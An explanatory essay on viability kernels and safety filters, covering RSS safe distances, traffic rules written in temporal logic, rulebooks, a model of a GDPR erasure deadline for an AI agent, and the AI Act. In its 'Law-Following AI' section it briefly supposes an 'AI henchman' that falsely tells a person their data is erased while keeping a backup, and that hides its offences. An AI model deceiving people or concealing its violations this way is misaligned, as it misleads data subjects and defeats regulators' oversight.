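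They then tested the complete system on 17 simulated robotics and driving tasks, with three training runs per task and 20 episodes per run. It stayed within the permitted cost on every task, where cost measures violations such as collisions or leaving the road. With the limit scaled to 1, its average cost was 0.04 on the robotics tasks and 0.03 on the driving tasks, the lowest of the seven methods compared. That is a good result for a benchmark, but the stated objective was zero violations. Also, when the proposed action fails the safety test, the controller picks the one with the lowest predicted cost from ten candidates, even if that action also fails the test.

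Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, work with more dimensions. For the class of systems they study, the best control in the continuous-time problem lies at one of its limits, just as the car at the edge of its kernel must brake fully. Their method therefore tries both limits of each control and compares the values of the resulting states, which avoids computing the gradient of V. They report accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions, and they moved a collision-avoidance filter from simulation to a physical remote-controlled car. These results concern accuracy and behaviour, and the networks remain approximations.

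Other methods guarantee safety only over a finite horizon, with a chosen probability or confidence level. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as viable if some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The horizon is finite because the model allows random disturbances of any size. The method's filter keeps the system away from failures and from regions where a learned model of the dynamics is uncertain, and those regions shrink as data accumulate. On a simulated cart that balances a pole and a simulated walking robot, this reduced failures during training at least 100-fold compared with established methods. The system is safe in the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate in the regions classed as certain. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*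 (2026) also combines a learned model with a finite horizon, and uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting error bands, to reach a chosen confidence level.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, avoid computing the kernel. They reward an agent for keeping its choice of actions random and penalise it for failures. Few viable actions remain at the edge of a kernel, so a safe agent can't act very randomly there, and the reward tends to push it back towards states with more options. In their experiments, this made agents more robust to disturbances of their actions. They prove that finite penalties can approximate the strict safety requirement as closely as desired but can't reproduce it exactly. With a large enough finite penalty, though, the agent's most likely action is the same as in the strictly constrained problem.

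Even when the whole kernel can't be computed, it is still possible to prove that a single controller is safe. Kresse and colleagues use controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. Starting from the initial states, their verifier computes boxes that contain every state the system can reach. If the boxes avoid all unsafe states and a further step adds no new states, the controller is safe forever in the model. If a box touches an unsafe state, the method works backwards to the latest step at which another action would have helped and changes the action only in the cells involved. They report successful repairs on three control problems, including a car moving in two dimensions. When the method finds no repair, it returns "unknown", because its boxes are larger than the true sets of reachable states and a safe controller may still exist.

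## Traffic law for automated vehicles: turning rules into sets of states

A car on a public road must avoid obstacles and obey traffic law. Legislators write traffic rules for human drivers and often leave quantities unspecified, partly so that courts can decide cases on incomplete evidence. Before a rule can help define L, the set of lawful states, someone must replace its words with quantities that a car can measure.

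In German law, for example, § 4(1) of the road traffic regulation (StVO) requires drivers to keep a safe distance. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) restate this rule for engineers as a requirement that a car stay far enough behind the vehicles in its lane to avoid a collision even if they stop suddenly. The required distance depends on how hard the car in front might brake, how hard the car behind can brake, and how soon it starts braking.

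### A formula for the safe distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the company Mobileye, proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The model interprets the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS sets out what a car must do so that it never causes a collision, given reasonable limits on what other drivers do. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a collision. No car can ensure that, since a car with traffic on all sides on a motorway can't stop the others from driving into it.

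For two cars travelling the same way in one lane, the minimum gap is

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)}.

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes a response time ρ to start braking, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. It then brakes at b_r or more, while b_f is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

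Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m during the response time and reaches 21 m/s, then needs 441/8 = 55.125 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The minimum gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 m.

The legal duty is now the set of all states (d, v_r, v_f) with d ≥ d_min. The set's size depends heavily on the parameters. If b_f had no limit, the rear car would have to treat the front car as already stationary and stay 65.4 m behind it. Maierhofer and colleagues use a similar formula without the acceleration term, and assume a response time of 0.3 s and braking of 10 m/s² for the rear car and 10.5 m/s² for the front car. At 20 m/s their formula gives 7 m, about a sixth of the RSS distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these parameters, because the values determine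 what one driver may assume about another.

### Why a compliant car causes no collision

RSS calls a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than d_min. The rear car must then make a "proper response". For ρ seconds it may accelerate at no more than a, and after that it must brake at b_r or more until the gap is large enough again or the car has stopped. A stationary car must not set off while the gap is too small.

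The proof that this car never hits the one in front is an induction over time. The gap is large enough when the car first sets off. Suppose it is large enough at some later time. If it stays that way, no collision occurs, because the gap has to become too small before the cars can touch. Otherwise, the proper response begins at the first moment the gap becomes too small. By the definition of d_min, the rear car can complete this response without a collision as long as the front car brakes no harder than b_f. The response ends with a large enough gap, or with the rear car waiting at a standstill until there is one. The argument then repeats from that point. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and carries out a proof of this kind, showing that no collisions occur in the direction of travel.

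The set d ≥ d_min is not controlled invariant. In the example, half a second after the front car starts braking fully, the gap is 39.1 m, but the formula requires 55.25 m for the new speeds of 21 and 16 m/s. The rear car is therefore outside the set, although it will still stop just in time if it now brakes at 4 m/s². Describing every state from which the response succeeds requires adding a clock to the state to record how much of the response time has passed.

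The guarantee assumes that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f. If the front car in the example braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car making only the minimum response would hit it at 6.3 m/s. The rear car must also be able to brake at b_r, which might not be possible on ice.

The sensors must also report the gap and the speeds correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat this as a statistical problem, with a target fatality probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour of driving, a thousandth of the figure they give for human drivers. Demonstrating that rate through test drives would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. They argue that proving the planner correct leaves only the sensors to validate, and that using redundant sensors reduces the data needed to about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. That reduction relies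 on the sensors failing independently, but fog, for instance, could degrade several at once.

With more than two cars on the road, a car's duties to the others could conflict. RSS avoids this on a straight road because every car ahead imposes an upper limit on acceleration, so a car that obeys the strictest limit obeys them all. Its only duty to the car behind is not to brake harder than b_f. Since b_r is smaller than b_f, a car in a queue can brake enough for the car ahead without braking too hard for the car behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that contradictions could arise if a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind.

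RSS would therefore place the duty on the truck in the earlier example, which had weak brakes and followed 10 m behind the car. With the other parameters unchanged, the truck would have to stay 73 m behind. If it follows at 10 m anyway, it will still hit the car, but RSS makes the truck responsible.

### Rules that concern a history

When another driver cuts in, the gap can become too small through no fault of the following car. Maierhofer and colleagues give the following car three seconds from the start of the cut-in to restore the gap. The cars' current positions and speeds don't show whether the three seconds have passed, so checking the rule requires a history of earlier states.

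To formalise a rule, they first collect the relevant statutes, court decisions and legal commentary. They then restate the rule precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers can check it, and define measurable terms such as "in the same lane". Finally they combine these terms in a formula of metric temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. G means "at all times from now on", F means "at some future time", and O means "at some past time". Each operator can carry a time interval. In simplified form, the distance rule is

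G(the other car is ahead in the same lane ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s](a cut-in began) ⇒ the gap is safe).

The exception for cut-ins is in the premise of the rule, before the arrow. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) handles exceptions the same way in linear temporal logic, an older and simpler language. Linear temporal logic can express the order of events but is unsuitable for durations such as three seconds, as *TR2MTL* (2024) notes. That paper uses language models to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic.

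Adding a clock that starts at the cut-in turns the formula into a set of states. A state is lawful if the gap is safe or the clock reads at most three seconds. As in the example with five credits, some of these lawful states are not viable. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the gap is 4 m, and the car behind has 0.1 seconds left to restore a safe gap. Even if the car in front holds its speed and the car behind brakes at 10 m/s², the gap grows only to 4.05 m, while the safe distance at the new speeds is 4.70 m. The car behind has not yet broken the rule, but to avoid breaking it, it needed to start braking fully at least 0.13 seconds before the deadline.

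Some rules refer to the future. One forbids a car from moving into the rightmost lane if a vehicle ahead on an access ramp is about to join the motorway. Its formula expresses "about to join" with the operator F, meaning that the vehicle will be on the motorway at some later time. A program that checks a recording can look ahead to see whether this happens, but a car on the road has to predict it or assume that every vehicle on the ramp will join.

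Maierhofer and colleagues tested their formulas on highD, a dataset of ordinary traffic on German motorways. They checked more than 2,500 vehicles, each for several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.92% |
| Speed limits | 77.92% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
| Not driving faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| Not impeding the traffic flow | 99.79% |
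| No stopping | 100% |
| No reversing or U-turns | 100% |
| Emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of the above | 36.56% |

These figures from 2020 measure how far ordinary driving departs from one formal version of the law, not how well automated cars obey it. Three formulas had perfect scores, but the situations they concern did not occur in the recordings, so those scores show only that the formulas raised no false alarms. Because the score for all rules together is low, a car confined strictly to L would probably drive differently from most of the traffic around it. Maierhofer and colleagues expect that automated cars could comply without disrupting traffic, since these cars react faster than people.

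Their group later extended the method to junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff), which covers traffic lights, signs and unregulated crossings. Engineers are still far from having a complete traffic code in this form. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) survey the field in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* and find that researchers often start with a subset, such as motorway rules, because encoding a whole code is laborious.

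Some newer systems look up the rules that apply to the current scene. One removes unlawful manoeuvres, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone, from the planner's options. In another, a language model reads the retrieved law and advises the planner, for example to stop for a school bus with flashing lights. Removing unlawful manoeuvres has the same weakness as any filter that checks only the next state. If a language model misreads a rule, the car will use the wrong L.

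### Driving with a verified fallback

No car can be guaranteed not to crash if other drivers may do anything physically possible. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a very slow car that cuts in front of a fast one and makes a crash unavoidable. Any useful kernel therefore needs an assumption about other drivers. For their study of adaptive cruise control, Chou and colleagues assumed that the car ahead never brakes harder than 0.97 m/s², which an emergency stop at 8 m/s² would violate.

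They used the resulting controlled invariant set to test existing controllers, including Comma AI's open-source driving software. The tests start at the edge of the set, where staying safe is difficult but possible. If a controller crashes while the other car behaves as assumed, the controller is at fault, because different actions would have prevented the crash.

Traffic law can also supply the assumption about how other road users behave. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines "legal safety" to mean that an automated vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The law then restricts what the car may do and also limits the set of states, Post(s, a), that the car has to expect after each action.

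Pek and Althoff describe such a system in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. An ordinary planner proposes a trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do. A verifier then computes all the space they could reach by moving legally. It finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car can still escape, and plans a fail-safe manoeuvre from there. This manoeuvre must end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place. The car may only drive trajectories that have passed this check. If the verifier can't approve the next proposal, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre it already has.

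The safety argument is again an induction, since the car starts with a verified fallback and replaces it only with another verified one. The car doesn't need to compute the whole kernel, because finding a single manoeuvre that works proves that its current state is viable. Pek and Althoff define the invariably safe set as the states from which a car can avoid collisions forever. This set changes as other vehicles move, and their method computes an inner approximation of it while the car is driving. The car may sometimes fall back unnecessarily, because it can fail to find a manoeuvre that exists.

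Pek and colleagues tested their method on critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. The vehicle executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored other road users. Tech Briefs, a trade magazine, reported that the tests were simulations based on data from drives through Munich. Pek and Althoff also tried their verifier on a real BMW 7 Series, including with random steering and acceleration commands.

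The guarantee requires the car to detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view and other road users to obey the law. The news site Inverse pointed out that the method does not protect against malicious driving, such as deliberately steering into traffic. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their own guarantee has a similar weakness, although it allows for every legal movement and their prediction can adjust when a particular driver misbehaves. They add that, if a collision occurs, the verification can prove that someone else broke the rules. That would help to settle liability.

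### A braking rule that shrinks the kernel

German law also forbids drivers to brake hard in front of others without a compelling reason. Maierhofer and colleagues derive their rule against unnecessary braking from this ban, which is in § 4(1) along with the duty to keep a distance. The rule restricts actions rather than states, so when the kernel is computed, it removes some of the actions that could have kept a state viable.

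Suppose the rule limited braking to 2 m/s² with no exceptions. A car at 20 m/s would need 400/4 = 100 m to stop, compared with 25 m if it could brake at 8 m/s². For a car at 20 m/s, every state between 25 and 100 m from an obstacle would drop out of the kernel, even though the rule sets no minimum distance from obstacles. The exception for a compelling reason restores these states, since a driver may brake hard to avoid hitting something. The state must therefore include whether such a reason exists.

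The 2 m/s² limit is a parameter that Maierhofer and colleagues chose, and their formula lifts it once the distance to the vehicle ahead is unsafe. At 20 m/s, their safe distance from a stationary vehicle is 26 m. If a car has broken down 50 m ahead, steady braking at 4 m/s² would stop the approaching car just in time, but the formula classes this as unnecessary. A car that followed the formula literally would brake at 2 m/s² until it was 18.7 m away and still moving at 16.6 m/s. It would then need about 7.3 m/s² to stop, so the formula would cause the abrupt braking that the rule is intended to prevent. A court would presumably accept a stationary car 50 m ahead as a compelling reason for braking at 4 m/s², so here the formula is probably stricter than the law.

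### When the rules conflict

Suppose a crate has fallen onto a motorway and the lanes beside it are full. The car must not hit the crate, so it has to stop unless a lane clears. But another formula from Maierhofer and colleagues forbids stopping on a motorway except in congestion or behind a stationary vehicle, and a crate is not a vehicle. Read literally, the two requirements leave the car with no lawful way to continue, however early it brakes, because it can't lawfully stop and stay where it is, as the car on the empty road could.

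RSS has a similar problem where roads merge. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example in which a car's proper response to one neighbour is to continue straight along one route, while its proper response to another is to stay in the centre of a different route. They resolve such conflicts by adding right-of-way rules. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes looking for conflicts in advance by modelling each rule as an automaton with clocks and running the automata together.

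Rules can still conflict, and when no available action satisfies all of them, a strict intersection gives no reason to prefer one action to another. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, rank the rules instead. In their system, developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy, an outcome is the complete course of events, including everyone else's movements. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a number for how badly it violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. For a speed limit, the number could be how long the car exceeds the limit, and for a rule against injuring people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies.

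A rulebook is a set of such rules ranked by priority, though some pairs may be unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When the rules form a single ranked list, the planner minimises violations of the first rule, uses the second to break ties, and so on.

If at least one available outcome violates no rule, the outcomes a rulebook ranks best are exactly those that strict intersection allows. To see why, let x violate no rule and let y violate at least one. For y to be as good as x, it would have to violate some higher-ranked rule less than x does, which is impossible because x violates none. So x is strictly better. The two approaches differ only when every available outcome violates some rule. Strict intersection then allows nothing, but a rulebook can still rank some outcomes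 above others.

For example, if a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and the next lane is free, a rulebook that ranks collisions above lane markings lets it cross a double solid line. Censi and colleagues also tested a case in which a collision was unavoidable. Two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and moved towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, which made the impact faster but meant the car was not at fault.

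Censi and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't make such choices alone, and that national or global regulations should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate. Their production software used about 15 rules in 2019, and they estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Adding a rule can upset the existing order of outcomes, so they allow new rules only at the bottom of the ranking.

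With a rulebook, a car is no longer guaranteed to stay in B. The ranking ensures only that the chosen outcome is no worse than the alternatives, so if every alternative breaks a rule, the car will break one. Censi and colleagues accept this and use "no concept of infeasibility", because the car still has to do something when every option is bad.

Like a collision check with a short horizon, a rulebook keeps the car out of situations where a violation is unavoidable only if the planner looks far enough ahead. The ranking also compares outcomes, so the planner has to predict each action's outcome, whereas the viability kernel allows for every possible outcome. A planner could combine the two by first excluding any action that could take the car out of the kernel of the top-ranked rule, such as the rule against collisions, and then using the rulebook to choose among the rest. As long as the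 assumptions about brakes, sensors and other drivers hold, compliance with the top-ranked rule would still be guaranteed, and only lower-ranked rules would be broken in a conflict.

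## An erasure request under data-protection law: deadlines, exceptions and unclear words

Data-protection law requires organisations to act by a deadline, as well as forbidding some actions, so an AI agent that does this work for a company can break the law by doing nothing. A parked car, by contrast, breaks few traffic rules, because most of them forbid something. Suppose the agent handles requests to erase personal data. The right to erasure comes from Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016).

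The company, as the "controller" of the data, must erase it "without undue delay" if any of six grounds applies. For example, the company may no longer need the data, or the person may have withdrawn the consent that made its use lawful. Under Article 12(3), the company must also tell the person, within one month of receiving the request, what action it has taken. It can extend this period by two months if the complexity and number of requests make that necessary, but it must explain the extension within the first month. This time limit applies to the reply, and the GDPR sets no number of days for the erasure itself. But a company must finish erasing the data before it can reply that it has erased everything, so the model here uses one deadline for both.

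The EDPB (2026), the board of European data-protection authorities, reviewed the right to erasure because people use it often and frequently complain about how organisations handle it. Thirty-two supervisory authorities took part, and 764 controllers answered their questionnaire. CADE's summary, *EDPB report highlights gaps in implementation of the right to erasure*, lists weak internal procedures, uncertainty about how long to keep data, and difficulty deleting data from backups.

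### Three stores and thirty days

Suppose, for this model only, that a month is 30 days and the person's data is in three stores: a customer database, a mailing list and a billing system. The agent can clear one store a day. The state is (t, r), where t is the number of days since the company received the request and r is the number of stores left to clear. A state is lawful if t is less than 30 or r is 0.

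Before the deadline, a state is viable exactly when r ≤ 30 − t, because the agent then has at least one day for each store it still has to erase. From (27, 3) it can pass through (28, 2) and (29, 1) to (30, 0). The state (28, 3) is still lawful on day 28, but the agent can no longer meet the deadline, because the best it can reach is (30, 1), with one store still holding the data.

| Day | 0 stores left | 1 store left | 2 stores left | 3 stores left |
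|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | viable | viable | viable | viable |
| 28 | viable | viable | viable | lawful but lost |
| 29 | viable | viable | lawful but lost | lawful but lost |
| 30 | viable | unlawful | unlawful | unlawful |

The deletion procedure for the kernel removes (29, 2) and (29, 3) in its first round and (28, 3) in its second. A filter that checks only whether the next day's state is lawful would let the agent do nothing until day 29, while one that checks whether that state is in the kernel would make the agent start by day 27.

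Any duty with a deadline needs a clock in the state. Here that clock is t. Two full stores are lawful on day 5 but unlawful on day 31, so no condition on r alone can express the rule. The clock must also use the start time set by law, which under Article 12(3) is when the company receives the request. If the request sat in an employee's inbox for two days before the agent saw it, and the agent counts from when it saw it, the agent will calculate its state as (27, 3) when it is actually (29, 3).

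The extension needs another variable to record whether the company sent its notice in time. An agent at (28, 3) can't count on the extension, because the company may extend only where necessary, and having waited four weeks is a poor reason. Article 12(3) also extends only the time for the reply, so the duty to erase without undue delay still applies.

Two requests that are each viable alone may not be viable together. If both are at (27, 3) and the agent can clear only one store a day, it has three days to clear six stores. On a shared calendar, all the requests are viable together if, for every coming deadline D, the requests due by D have at most D − t stores left to clear in total. The agent will then meet every deadline if it always works on the unfinished request with the earliest deadline.

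Failures narrow the kernel further. Suppose each attempt to clear a store fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The strict kernel then contains only states with r = 0, since every attempt could fail. But an agent that starts on day 27 misses the deadline 27% of the time, while one that starts on day 20 misses it about once in 2.7 million requests. For this duty, a probability is more informative than the strict kernel, provided that the failures really are independent. The agent cannot meet the deadline at all if the person's data is in a backup that the company can overwrite only every 35 days and, on day 0, the next overwriting is more than 30 days away.

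*GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019), which looks at how cloud systems conflict with the regulation, argues that all personal data should have a time-to-live, a period after which the system deletes it. Every record would then have a deletion deadline, even if nobody asked for its erasure. But the paper wrongly calls the right to erasure unconditional. The right applies only when one of the six grounds is met, and Article 17(3) lists five exceptions.

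### A tax rule that requires one record to stay

Suppose the billing system holds an invoice that tax law requires the company to keep for six years. An engineer encodes two requirements: no store contains any of the person's data from day 30 on, and the invoice exists on every day of the six years. Both can be met through day 29, but no state satisfies both from day 30 on. The deletion procedure then works backwards, removing the states of day 29, then those of day 28, and so on. After 30 rounds no states remain, so under this encoding the company could not avoid a violation once the request arrived.

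The GDPR avoids this conflict through Article 17(3)(b), which lifts the duty to erase to the extent that the company needs the data to comply with a legal obligation under EU or member-state law. If r counts only stores that hold data outside this exception, the kernel is again r ≤ 30 − t, and the invoice stays. Because the exception applies only "to the extent" that the data is needed, the company can keep the invoice but not the purchase history next to it. If an American statute were the sole reason for keeping the invoice, this exception would not apply, and the company would need another, such as the one for legal claims, to avoid the conflict.

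Lawyers and logicians call a rule defeasible if it holds unless an exception applies. Exceptions can have exceptions of their own, as in Article 21. A company may process some data because of its legitimate interests. If the person objects, the company must stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests. But if the processing is for direct marketing, the company must stop whatever its grounds.

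A plain intersection of the separate provisions misrepresents such rules. Adding a set to an intersection can only shrink it, whereas adding an exception makes more states lawful. No set that stands for Article 17(3)(b) alone could therefore have the right effect when an engineer intersects it with the rest. The engineer has to combine each rule with its exceptions first. If G is the set of states in which the duty to erase is due, X the set in which an exception covers all the data that remains, and E the set in which the company has erased everything, the lawful set is

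(not G) ∪ X ∪ E.

Sets of this kind can be intersected safely, so the definition B = I ∩ C ∩ L still holds as long as L is what the law as a whole permits. An exception also differs from a ranking of conflicting rules, because a company that keeps the invoice under an exception breaks no rule.

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) writes GDPR principles as formulas over the sequence of events that an agent produces, so that a monitor can check them while the agent runs. The consent formula has an exception in its premise, so an agent needs earlier consent for a purpose unless the purpose counts as a legitimate interest. The erasure formula has no exception and no deadline. It forbids every disclosure of a person's data after an erasure event for that person, so it would report a violation if a company sent a retained invoice to a tax inspector. Both formulas describe safety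 properties, since no later event can repair a violation. An adequate encoding of Article 17 probably needs both temporal logic and default logic, which formalises conclusions that hold unless something defeats them. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) cites work on both.

Some exceptions also depend on evidence. Article 21 lets the company continue processing the data only if it "demonstrates" its grounds, so having good grounds is not enough. The state therefore has to include what the company can prove, and an agent that deletes its own records of the decision could turn a lawful state into an unlawful one.

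### States, actions, histories and duties of providers

Some requirements in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, fit the model less well. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and added Article 4a, which permits companies, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in AI systems. This article alone contains four types of requirement.

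| What the requirement governs | Condition in Article 4a(1) | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The data has security protection, including pseudonymisation | A condition on the present state |
| Action | Nobody transmits the data to other parties | A ban on certain actions |
| History | The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | A clock and a record of the correction |
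| Conduct of the people responsible | The company's records explain why it needed the data | A separate check on the company |

The first three types of condition fit into L, although the history needs extra variables. Conditions of the fourth type often do not. A variable can record whether a document exists, but the amended Article 11(1) also requires a high-risk system's technical documentation to demonstrate that the system complies with the Act's requirements. Compliance depends on the whole system, including its design and everything it might do, so it cannot be determined from any single state.

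Other provisions have even less to do with the system's state. Article 4 of the AI Act requires companies that provide or deploy AI systems to take measures that support AI literacy among their staff, but not to guarantee any particular level. Testing what employees know would therefore not show whether a company has complied. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, in proportion to the size of the organisation. Under Article 25(2), a company whose product someone else has turned into a high-risk system generally has to help the new provider comply, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. The software could run in the same way whether or not the two companies cooperate.

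New bans in Article 5 cover AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider may not market a system if its design makes such output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and it lacks adequate safeguards. Reproducibility depends on how the system would behave over many runs, so one run can't show it. The ban applies to an organisation using the system only if its purpose is to make such material, so the system's state would have to include a person's purpose. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) raises the same problem for the GDPR's limits on data collection, which a program can check only if someone has defined "purpose" precisely and found a way to compare it with what the software does.

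An agent could therefore stay in B forever while its provider breaks the law. The practical approach is to treat these duties as conditions for running the system at all and have people check them separately.

### Words without a fixed edge

"Undue delay" has no fixed limit either. Lawyers call such terms open-textured, and the GDPR contains many others, including "reasonable steps" and "disproportionate effort". In the model, a company that could have cleared all three stores by day 3 but waited until day 27 for no reason has probably delayed unduly. Some states with r ≤ 30 − t may therefore already be unlawful, and a filter that checks only this formula would permit them.

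A cautious designer can replace the unclear set with a smaller one whose members are almost certainly lawful. For example, the company might decide to finish erasure within seven days, which gives r ≤ 7 − t. The agent can then enforce a precise limit. If a court would accept any erasure within a week, the guarantee is as strong as before.

But caution about one duty can make it harder to be cautious about another. Under Article 12(6), a company with reasonable doubts about who sent the request may ask for more information. If the person takes ten days to answer, the agent can't both confirm their identity and finish within seven days, and erasing an account at an impostor's request does harm the agent may be unable to undo. The law itself probably contains no conflict, because a delay with a good reason is not undue. The conflict comes from replacing "undue delay" with a seven-day limit.

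Another approach is to estimate the probability that each action breaks the law and forbid any action whose probability exceeds a limit. This allows for doubt about both the facts and the law. However, small risks add up over thousands of requests, so a limit on each action does not limit the total risk. A yearly limit on the expected number of breaches would help, but the state must then include how much of that limit the agent has used. The estimate must also be of the probability of breaking the law rather than of being caught, or the agent would have a reason to hide what it does. Above all, someone has to show that the probabilities are accurate, which is hard where few courts have ruled on similar facts.

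A language model can instead read the regulation and the case file and judge whether a delay is justified. It could take the identity check into account without a written rule for it. However, a different description of the same facts may produce a different answer, so its judgement does not define a fixed set of allowed states. Computing a kernel would also require its judgement on every future state as well as the present one. Small postponements are a particular risk. Waiting one more day looks harmless on day 12 and again on day 13, so a model that judges each day separately could approve a month of delay.

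These methods work better together than alone. The agent can treat day 30 as a hard limit and compute the kernel from it. It can then use a language model to judge whether a delay within that limit has a good reason, and pass doubtful cases to a person early enough to leave time for the erasure. Only compliance with the hard limit is proved in this arrangement. Whether the agent also avoids undue delay depends on how good the judgements are.

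### The case for law-following AI

The legal article *Law-Following AI* argues for relying on such judgement more broadly. It says AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should rigorously comply with a broad set of laws and refuse illegal orders. Earlier scholars mostly imagined engineers translating a few rules into code, because they assumed that computers could not interpret open-textured law. The article argues that frontier models can already reason about legal texts with some reliability, and that future agents could look up statutes, track changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases.

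The article contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and obey the law only when that serves the user. A henchman may behave well most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid attention. In the erasure case, a henchman might tell the person that the data is gone while leaving a copy in a backup that no regulator is likely to inspect. People obey the law partly out of respect for it and partly from fear of the consequences, but a henchman obeys only to avoid consequences for its user. Making the user liable therefore does less to restrain a henchman where liability is weak. The article's main example is government, where immunity often protects officials and the state.

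At present the GDPR binds the company, and L translates the company's duties into limits on its agent. *Law-Following AI* also proposes that the law impose duties on agents directly, without giving them rights.

One objection is that nobody can define lawbreaking completely enough to program an agent to avoid it, so the agent's obedience would depend on training that developers can't fully verify. If developers could reliably train an agent to obey the law, they could presumably also train it to do what its user wants, and society could hold the user responsible as it does now. Law has some advantages as a target, since its texts are public and courts settle disputes about them. And if only the user is liable, a loyal agent has a reason to conceal its offences. But users who want an agent without scruples may choose one that isn't trained to obey the law. The article predicts a market for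 such henchmen and suggests that, in some high-stakes settings, anyone who wants to deploy an agent should first have to show that it follows the law.

The article leaves open which laws agents should follow and whether they may take some legal risks, but it treats core criminal, constitutional and tort law as much more important than niche areas. The laws agents should follow might not include a duty to erase customer data.

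Refusing illegal orders is also not enough to meet duties like this one. An agent at (28, 3) that refuses every unlawful action will still miss the deadline, because the violation here is a failure to act. A law-following agent has to plan ahead to keep a lawful course open, which requires some version of the viability calculation, even if the agent does it in ordinary language.

### When the law itself changes

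A state can become unlawful even if nobody changes the system. Tax law requires the company to keep the invoice for six years, so keeping it is lawful during that time. This exception to erasure then ends, and the company must erase the invoice without undue delay unless another exception applies.

Since L depends on time, so does B. Let Bₜ be the allowed set on day t. A state in Bₜ is viable if some action leads only to states that are viable on day t + 1:

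Kₜ = {s ∈ Bₜ : there is an action a with Post(s, a) ⊆ Kₜ₊₁}.

If the state includes the date, the set of allowed states is fixed again and the ordinary calculation applies. This works for deadlines already announced in law, but legislators can change them.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are a recent example. The duties for uses listed in its Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in certain regulated products to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date.

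Suppose a company had promised a customer a new hiring tool for September 2026. The tool would work by then but need another nine months of development to meet the high-risk duties. On 1 July 2026, a calculation based on the law then in force would have shown no lawful way to keep the promise. Four weeks later, a change in the law had postponed those duties until December 2027, so they no longer prevented the company from keeping its promise. This change enlarged the kernel even though the tool stayed the same.

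The same amendment also shrinks the allowed set. Its bans on sexual images apply from 2 December 2026, so the AI Act can permit a use on 1 December and prohibit it the next day, although other laws may already forbid it.

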